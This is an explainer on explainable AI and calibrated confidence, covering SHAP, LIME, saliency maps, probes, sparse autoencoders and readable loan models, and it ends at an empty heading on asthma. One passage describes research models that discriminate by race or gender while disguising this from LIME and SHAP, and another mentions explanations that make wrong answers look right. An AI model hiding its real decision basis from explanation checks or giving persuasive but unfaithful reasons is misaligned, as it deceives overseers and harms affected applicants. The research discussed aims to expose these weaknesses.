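# Explainable AI by design: built-in explanations and calibrated uncertainty in language and decision models

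## What explanations and confidence scores are for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, where a program derives its rules from examples and the rules are often too large or complicated for anyone to read. A neighbouring field studies uncertainty, including how to measure reliably how likely an output is to be right. Developers can add explanations and confidence scores to a finished system, or design the system from the start to produce them along with its answers. Both fields deal with systems that make decisions, such as who gets credit, which diagnosis fits or where a message should go, and with systems that write text.

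### A refused loan and a medical answer

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) tries out different kinds of explanation on an invented loan applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and six years of employment. In one version, the bank uses a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the credit score is at least 600. It is not, so the bank refuses the loan without checking the applicant's income.

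US law gives applicants who are refused credit a right to know why. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a creditor must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Telling applicants that they fell short of the creditor's qualifying score is not enough. The rule does not require the notice to give the chance that the refusal is a mistake. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a separate circular on refusals by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the official comments on the rule cover automated credit scoring.

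Suppose someone with diabetes asks a chatbot whether a cough medicine is safe alongside their tablets, and gets a fluent yes. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, 29% of adults said they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Only 56% were confident they could tell whether the information they got was true.

This person most needs to know how likely the yes is to be right. They probably cannot check it, since people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). Chatbots commonly offer only a standing warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", which appears under right and wrong answers alike.

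"Why" also means something different to these two people. The applicant wants to know which facts in the file led to the decision. The person with diabetes wants evidence that the answer is true, such as a drug label or a guideline, and may not care what went on inside the chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate the question of when to believe an output from the question of what supports it. They look for the support in training data, using methods that estimate which training examples most influenced an answer. Knowing this is useful, but it is still a fact about the model, and the training examples can themselves be wrong.

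An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong decision. Suppose a clerk typed 580 where the credit report had 680. The tree's explanation for refusing the applicant, that the score is below 600, accurately describes the wrong decision and shows the applicant what to dispute. Even a very good confidence score on the same refusal would give the applicant nothing to correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can also give a wrong answer with an explanation that correctly reflects how it got there.

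### How a neural network produces an output

Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, need a special field of research to explain how they reach their outputs, unlike a decision tree of three questions, which a person can read directly.

A network works on numbers. For a loan, these are the figures in the file. For text, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are values set during training, and passes a new list, called a hidden state, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries in a hidden state. Whatever they come to represent is a by-product of training, so people have to investigate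 it afterwards.

The last layer gives every possible output a raw score, its logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates become probabilities of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. In a loan model, the candidates might be "approve" and "refuse". In a language model, they are all the tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to pick the next, repeating until the answer is complete. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer also mixes information between positions in the text, so the hidden state at one word can depend on the words before it.

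If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 95%, multiplying them gives about 60%. This is the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. A true statement can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only a share of the probability. The person with diabetes never sees these numbers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, users see only the text, so any confidence they perceive has to come from what the text states or how sure it sounds.

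### Explanations: post-hoc or built-in, faithful or plausible

In another version of the loan case from Bello and colleagues, the bank uses a model that nobody can read and applies a separate method, called SHAP, to the finished model. SHAP divides the model's output among its inputs, giving each a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. The credit score gets −0.35, income −0.25, existing debt of $10,000 −0.15, and length of employment +0.10. This is called a post-hoc explanation because SHAP computes it after the model is trained and plays no part in the training.

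The decision tree needs no second procedure to explain its result, because its questions are the steps that produce that result. A reader can also use the tree to find what would change the outcome. An applicant with a credit score of at least 600 gets the loan if their income is above $40,000 or they have at least two years of employment. This applicant has six years of employment, so they need only 20 more points on their credit score to get the loan, with no change in income.

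The SHAP values do not support that kind of conclusion. When the imaginary applicant asks what a higher income would have done, OpenAI's GPT-4 replies that at about $50,000 the contribution "might shift closer to 0 or above". This is a reasonable guess worded as an explanation. GPT-4 generated it from the context in its prompt, and the same reply includes an offer to run a simulation, so nobody had yet tried the higher income on the loan model.

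Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two kinds by whether the computation uses the readable parts, so that changing them changes the output. Changing the tree's cutoff from 600 to 570 gets this applicant the loan, while deleting the SHAP values has no effect on the loan model's output. Some networks have readable parts plus a side channel that lets information bypass them. Gao and colleagues still count these as built-in, but acknowledge that such designs sacrifice some of the match between explanation and computation for capability.

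Terminology varies. Gao and colleagues use "intrinsic" to mean built-in. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes an older usage in which "interpretable" models are those that people can understand directly and "explainability" covers the secondary methods for all other models, but many authors use the two words interchangeably. A built-in explanation may also be unreadable. Every branch of a decision tree is part of the model's computation, but no one could follow a tree with thousands of branches. When the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for readable models in high-stakes decisions, the obvious candidates were models small enough to read, which are too small to write a paragraph of text.

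An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. The comments on the US credit rule require faithfulness, not plausibility. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor must disclose the real reason (the comments give "age of automobile" as an example) even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a faithful and lawful notice can still leave the applicant confused.

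Chatbots usually have the opposite problem. When asked to explain its answer, a chatbot produces fluent reasons, which Herrewijnen and colleagues describe as highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. One group of researchers uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since technical terms that impress a layperson may strike a doctor as nonsense.

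Plausibility is easy to measure roughly by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure. With a small decision tree, anyone can check the stated reason against the tree's questions. With a large network, nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. The reliability of a claim that an explanation is faithful therefore depends on the test used to support it.

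Different people need different explanations, and Bello and colleagues propose three levels of explanation for different audiences. Such levels are also called "layers" in this field, but "level" is clearer because "layer" also means a stage of a network. The algorithmic and domain-based level serves mainly developers and researchers, with material such as SHAP values. At the human-centred level, domain experts such as bankers question the explanation and help to refine it. The social level puts the result into everyday language for customers and the public, with language models conducting the conversation. This division is sensible, but Bello and colleagues call it a conceptual foundation that still needs empirical validation, and their evidence consists of invented loan cases with dialogues by GPT-4. Errors at the first level also carry over to the other two. If the SHAP values misdescribe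 the model, a friendly paraphrase only makes the mistake easier to believe.

### Confidence: calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a probability that an answer is correct. Calibration is the match between such scores and the facts: of the answers with a score of 80%, 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is possible to have the first without any of the second:

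- Confidence score on each of 100 answers: 70%.
- Number of those answers that are right: 70.

If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to act on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use this same case. A second model, equally well calibrated, also gets 70 of 100 right, but it gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. A user who ignores the answers marked 40% reduces the error rate from 30% to 10% but loses 16 correct answers.

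Withholding doubtful answers can mean losing many correct ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones at a level they consider typical of published methods. Cutting its error rate to 5% this way meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They also point out that hedging every answer doesn't show which ones are more doubtful, even if the amount of hedging fits the model's overall error rate. The standing warning under a chatbot's answers has the same problem.

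Confidence scores can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. If a right answer scores 99% and a wrong one scores 95%, the ranking is correct but the scores are far too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses such a pair of predictions to argue that researchers should evaluate both properties together.

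*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration also depends on both the model and the set of questions. A score that is accurate over the whole set can be badly off for part of it. Suppose half of a chatbot's medical questions concern common complaints, which it answers correctly 90% of the time, and half concern drug interactions, which it answers correctly 50% of the time. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who asks about taking cough medicine with diabetes tablets has only a 50% chance of getting a correct answer.

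For the loan, even the meaning of "right" isn't obvious. If the model predicts default, a refusal is right when the applicant would have failed to repay, but the bank never finds out because it didn't make the loan.

### Trust and reliance

Whatever a system provides in the way of reasons and scores, people still have to do something with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions that people make with AI advice, treat trust as an attitude, namely that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as behaviour that others can observe, such as accepting or rejecting a piece of advice. Either can occur without the other. A loan officer may distrust the bank's model and have to use it regardless. (The applicant does not rely on the model in this sense at all. They are simply subject to it.)

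People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. High accuracy can hide over-reliance. An officer who accepts every recommendation from a 90%-accurate model will usually be right, but has shown no ability to catch the model's errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether better warnings help people judge when to rely on a chatbot. They randomly assigned 500 participants to see either the usual generic disclaimer or one of four more detailed sets of cards about the risks of language models. Some sets focused on health, and some explained which features of the models cause the risks. The detailed cards moderately lowered trust in language models for health information (by 0.45 of a standard deviation), and the health-specific ones lowered it further. The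 cards did not make participants more confident in judging when to rely on a chatbot. However, participants who knew more about AI reported more confidence in this judgment after seeing the cards, while those who enjoyed analytical thinking less reported less.

These are questionnaire answers, and nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject medical advice, so the result concerns trust and self-assessment more than reliance itself. Greater confidence would not clearly have been an improvement either, because without the cards, the participants who understood language models least reported more trust in them and more confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

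## Why an explanation made after training can mislead

Scores for parts of the input, such as the SHAP values in the loan example, are called attributions. They depend on several choices in how the software calculates them, and different choices can give different explanations of the same decision, even though the scores look like measurements of the model.

### How LIME, SHAP and gradients score an input

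LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how it works:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for example by adding random noise to each number.
2. It runs the model on all the copies.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
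4. It fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient for each feature (an item of input, such as income). These coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, for a model *f*, LIME looks for the linear formula *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the copies *x*′, *π* is the weight of each copy, and Ω is a penalty for using many features. With text, the features are words. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, point out that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output.

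SHAP's scores do add up. They are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. The software adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model gives loan applicants risk points based on whether they have a mortgage and whether they are behind on its payments. It gives 10 points when both features are present, 6 when only the first is, 2 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is.

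| Order of joining | Mortgage adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, then late payments | 6 | 4 |
| Late payments, then mortgage | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 3 |

The number of feature combinations doubles with each extra feature, so a model with 30 features has over a billion. KernelSHAP, a common version of the method, tests only a sample of them and fits a linear formula as LIME does, using weights from the game-theoretic rule.

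Gradient methods calculate how fast a network's output would change if each input value changed slightly. For an image, this gives a number for every pixel, usually shown as a heat map called a saliency map. A gradient describes only very small changes. In the bank's decision tree, one more point on the refused applicant's credit score makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though 20 more points would get them the loan.

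A neural network's output can level off in a similar way. Integrated gradients is a method that tries to correct for this. It starts from a baseline input *x̄*, such as an all-black image, gradually changes it into the real input *x*, and averages the gradient of the output *S* along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input.

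### Attributions that depend on impossible cases

An applicant without a mortgage cannot be behind on mortgage payments, so the 2 points for late payments alone belong to an applicant who cannot exist. The model can still score this applicant, but no training example helped determine what that score should be. Suppose a second model gives the impossible applicant 8 points and scores every real applicant the same as the first model does. The attributions are now 4 for the mortgage and 6 for the late payments, so late payments have replaced the mortgage as the main reason for the score, even though no real applicant's score has changed.

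Most models cannot process an application with the income left blank, so SHAP fills the blank with values from other applicants. This can produce combinations of values that never occur together.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely on race or gender but did not discriminate when an input looked artificial. They tested a model that used only race on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida and their estimated risk of reoffending. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP moved race out of first place for 84% of them. For a model that used only gender on German loan data, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in 91% of cases, and SHAP moved gender out of first place in 85%. Disguising the COMPAS model against SHAP also changed some of its decisions, which matched those of the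 openly discriminatory model for only 91% of defendants.

Few developers would deliberately build a model to mislead an explanation method, but the same weakness affects ordinary models. When Slack and colleagues plotted LIME's altered copies of the COMPAS records next to the real ones, the two groups looked clearly different. LIME's explanations therefore depend partly on how the model treats inputs it will never receive in normal use.

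### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and drew a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change.

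Maps of plain gradients did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers to mark important regions of the image. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, did not change however many layers were random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, did not change either.

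Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been given random weights, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss this change.

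In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them, reaching over 95% accuracy on those images. The networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any trained model, produces very similar pictures.

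*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how far this counts against Guided Backpropagation. It argues that such a comparison has to rule out other influences on the maps. In a modified test on tasks designed for the purpose, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well, so the result may depend on the task as well as the method. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

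### Explanations that contradict each other

Running several explanation methods may not be a reliable safeguard, because the methods can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

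The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. With news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But on images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). In a separate survey, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods. In 86% of responses, people either chose by a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

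In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME ranked the features of the same credit-risk model differently. They shared eight of their ten most important features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. A gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities, so they need not match. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement between methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, the same altered inputs and the same definition of the output when a feature is missing.

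Random variation can also make an explanation misleading. LIME and KernelSHAP both use random samples, so running either one twice on the same case gives slightly different attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise before testing whether grouping numeric values into bands changed the attribution for age. The change was larger than the noise in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. Without the noise measurement, the changes in LIME's other four conditions could have been mistaken for real effects.

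Correlated features cause a problem that more sampling cannot fix. If applicants with high incomes also tend to have large savings, one model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful to a single model and stable from one trained model to the next. The most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of several models makes the ranking steadier, but a bank that uses only one of those models still has to explain that model.

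*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Data scientists would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Why attributions cannot answer "what if?"

The refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be relied on for such questions without further assumptions about the model. Their theorem covers all methods with two properties:

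- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for a set of comparison cases.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

A model with only one feature, income, shows why these properties can mislead. Suppose it gives an applicant with an income of $28,000 a 30% chance of approval, and its average for all applicants is 50%. Completeness then requires an attribution of −20 percentage points for income. That subtraction doesn't use the model's output at $29,000, so the chance of approval there could be higher, lower or the same.

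The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case in question, some model has both, provided the class of models is flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell whether income helps or hurts in the model. Any rule they use will, in the worst case, raise false alarms at least as often as it detects a real effect.

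This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five of tables and three of images). They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted which direction of change raised the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

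All these methods do recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. In other cases, people can easily read too much into the numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, but even a value of zero does not show this.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. A general search can take many runs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to test whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. That many runs would detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. But answering the loan applicant's question about an income of $50,000 takes one run.

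### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other post-hoc methods examine the network's hidden states. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in those states, while keeping the network's weights fixed. To find out whether a medical chatbot represents that a patient has diabetes, researchers could run it on texts about people with and without the disease, collect the hidden states from one layer, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart.

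If the probe works on new texts, the information is present in that layer, but the chatbot may not use it when answering. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Guide Labs, cites studies in which probes found features that the network did not use. Probes have even recovered information accurately from randomised representations of text.

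Researchers also have to decide in advance which concept a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to discover the concepts itself. It is a second network, which converts a hidden state *h* into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros, and then tries to reconstruct *h* from that list:

*z* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The function *σ* keeps the entries of *z* non-negative and helps make most of them zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*. Each entry of *z* is a feature, which here means a pattern in the hidden states. Researchers then usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, such as "sentiment terms".

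The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, using 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B model, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the hidden states, not a full list of what the model uses.

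Later work is less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small, older model from OpenAI. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, though this figure is not directly comparable to the 30% because their autoencoders were much smaller. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable ones had little effect on the model's predictions, and many of them responded only to things like punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the hidden states in each run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

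A stable feature can still be a poor guide to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of them four types of autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, three types found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the hidden states, which researchers might normally take as a sign of success.

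Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts had to stay random or close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well labels fitted their features, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On how well single features detect concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. The restricted versions that came closest to the fully trained ones were generally those that could still learn a little, while those with fully random parts often did worse. Korznikov and colleagues treat these results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders don't work.

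*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that misleading explanations are a problem across the whole field. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analysis of a brain scan found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation and stating the finding's uncertainty.

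### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Guide Labs sets five conditions for built-in explanations, which also help to show what goes wrong in each of these cases.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts that receive attributions take part in computing the output. | A probe detects diabetes in a layer, but the chatbot never uses that information. |
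| Agreement | The attributions predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes those parts. | The SHAP value for income does not show whether a higher income would help. |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of change. | A Shapley value depends on an applicant who is behind on a mortgage they don't have. |
| Interpretation | The description that people see is accurate. | A part with the label "sports" also carries information about gender. |
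| Coverage | The parts account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder. | An autoencoder fails to reconstruct some of the hidden state, and the explanation leaves this out. |

Madsen and colleagues say that gradients, probes and sparse autoencoders all fail on agreement. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, but people usually care about larger ones. A probe shows that information is present but not that it has any effect, and an autoencoder can reconstruct a hidden state without finding the parts that affect the output. Madsen and colleagues make the same objection to the reasoning that chatbots write out before an answer. Guided Backpropagation also fails on agreement, at least on the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used, because its map stays the same when the weights change and so cannot predict what the network will do.

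SHAP fails on validity because its altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Slack and colleagues exploited this failure with their disguised models. SHAP can also fail on agreement even when all its inputs are realistic, as in the income example, where the subtraction gives no information about nearby incomes.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these standards because it designed its own model, Steerling-8B, to meet them. But other people can test most of the conditions, and the company does not claim that a model which meets them is fully transparent. The guarantee covers only the kinds of explanation that the developer specifies. The conditions also allow some explanations computed after training. For example, removing a word to see how the output changes is a valid test if the model often saw texts with missing words during training.

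### What post-hoc methods are good for

Anyone who can run a model can apply LIME or KernelSHAP to it. A bank can therefore use them on a model it bought from a supplier or trained years ago, whereas a built-in explanation would require replacing the model.

Explanations made after training can also find real faults. Before Slack and colleagues disguised their COMPAS model, LIME correctly identified race as the only feature that mattered, with a coefficient of −0.42 for one defendant and an average of zero for the other features. Atakishiyev and colleagues list this kind of debugging among the main uses of explanations. A developer can tolerate some false leads because they can change the suspicious feature and rerun the model, but an applicant who gets a wrong reason in a letter usually can't check it.

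Post-hoc methods are stronger when they change something inside the network and measure the effect, because this gives direct evidence of what the change does to the output. In one such test, which Korznikov and colleagues used, researchers replace some of the features that an autoencoder finds for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the features work as intended, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that people in Paris speak French.

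Even so, a successful edit may not confirm the researchers' explanation of why it worked. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on this test and fully trained ones scored 0.72, so success does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Gao and colleagues also point out that these experiments explain small details of a network, and that it is hard to combine many such details into an account of how the whole model behaves.

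### Checks before relying on a post-hoc explanation

1. Write down the question. If it is what would happen under a particular change, make that change and run the model.
2. Record the output, baseline and grouping of features that the method uses. Compare two methods only if these match.
3. Run the method several times on the same case, and ignore differences that are no larger than the variation between runs.
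4. For a neural network, repeat the explanation on a copy with random weights. If it looks much the same, don't use it to explain what the network has learned.
5. Change the features with the highest scores to other realistic values, and check whether the output moves as the explanation implies.
6. If important features are correlated, retrain the model a few times and see whether the same ones stay at the top.

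## Building a decision model that people can read

A bank that has to give reasons for its refusals can avoid most of the problems with SHAP and similar methods by using a model that its staff can read. How much accuracy this costs varies from one dataset to another, so the bank has to measure it:

1. Set aside some data for testing. If the model will judge future applicants, use the most recent ones.
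2. Fit a strong opaque model. Its accuracy on the test data is the yardstick.
3. Fit several readable models, starting with the smallest.
4. Compare them with the yardstick, and check that any gap is larger than the variation between repeated splits of the data.
5. Ask people who know the subject to read the best of the readable models and look for rules that make no sense.
6. Correct the data or the model, and test again.

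The usual baseline is a gradient-boosted tree model, such as XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) presents a newer option, a neural network with 220 million parameters that ranks first on several benchmarks of tabular data. Carefully tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still do better on very large tables, on data from later dates than the training data, and on new groups, such as patients at a hospital the model hasn't seen. Lenders always predict for later dates, so they should try more than one baseline.

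### Sparse trees and scoring systems

A decision tree is sparse if it has few leaves, the end points where it gives an answer. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend trees for fairly clean data in which categories interact in complicated ways. The best tree *f* for *n* training cases *z*ᵢ is the one that minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ Loss(*f*, *z*ᵢ) + *C* × (number of leaves)

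The developer chooses *C*. If the loss is the error rate and *C* is 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower that rate by more than one percentage point to be worth adding.

Most software doesn't search for the best tree overall. CART, a method from 1984, picks the best question for the top of the tree, then the best one for each branch, and never goes back to fix a poor choice. On a small artificial test problem called Monk 2, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that got 69% of new cases right. GOSDT, a program that does search for the best overall tree, produced one with 9 leaves that got 73% right. In 2021, such programs could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. By 2025, they took seconds or minutes even on large datasets (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*).

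A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few conditions and adds them up. An invented one for loans might look like this:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Income above $40,000 | +2 |
| Debt above a third of income | −3 |
| At least two years in employment | +1 |

The applicant with an income of $28,000, debts of $10,000 and six years of employment scores −2. A second table would convert each total into a probability of repayment. Doctors and courts use scoring systems because people can memorise them. Developers often build one by rounding the coefficients of a linear model, but the rounding errors can add up. Newer methods therefore search directly for the best whole-number coefficients.

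### Additive models

A scoring system treats an income of $41,000 the same as one of $400,000. A generalized additive model (GAM) instead gives each input its own curve, so the effect of income can rise steeply at first and then level off. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *f*₀ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

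where *p* is the probability of approval, *f*₀ is a baseline, each *f*ᵢ is the curve for one input, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the probability is 50%, and negative when it is lower.

Suppose a model without pairs gives another applicant these values:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.0 |
| Income | +0.8 |
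| Debt | −1.5 |
| Credit history | +0.2 |
| Total | −1.5 |

The probability of approval is 1 / (1 + *e*^1.5), or about 18%. If the debt term were zero, the log-odds would be 0 and the probability would be 50%. The terms look like SHAP values, but the model itself adds them up to reach its decision.

These terms are still easy to misread. A debt term of zero usually doesn't mean zero debt, because the software shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. To find out what repaying $5,000 would do, the bank has to read the debt curve at the new amount, along with any pair term that includes debt. The same change in log-odds also has less effect on a strong applicant's chance. Adding 1.5 raises this applicant's chance by 32 percentage points, but it would raise a 95% chance by less than 4.

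The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model. Its training software cycles through the inputs many times. For each input, it fits a very small tree to the remaining error using only that input. It then adds up the trees for each input and stores the result as a lookup table, which people can view as a graph. After fitting the single inputs, the software looks for the pairs of inputs that best reduce the error that remains.

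Full lookup tables can be long. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, counted an average of 2,278 entries per EBM on 24 real datasets, not far below the 3,051 leaves in LightGBM's trees. This count overstates how hard the EBM is to read, because a person can take in a hundred entries at once if they form a smooth curve. But checking every graph and pair is still a lot of work for an auditor.

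### The false rule about asthma

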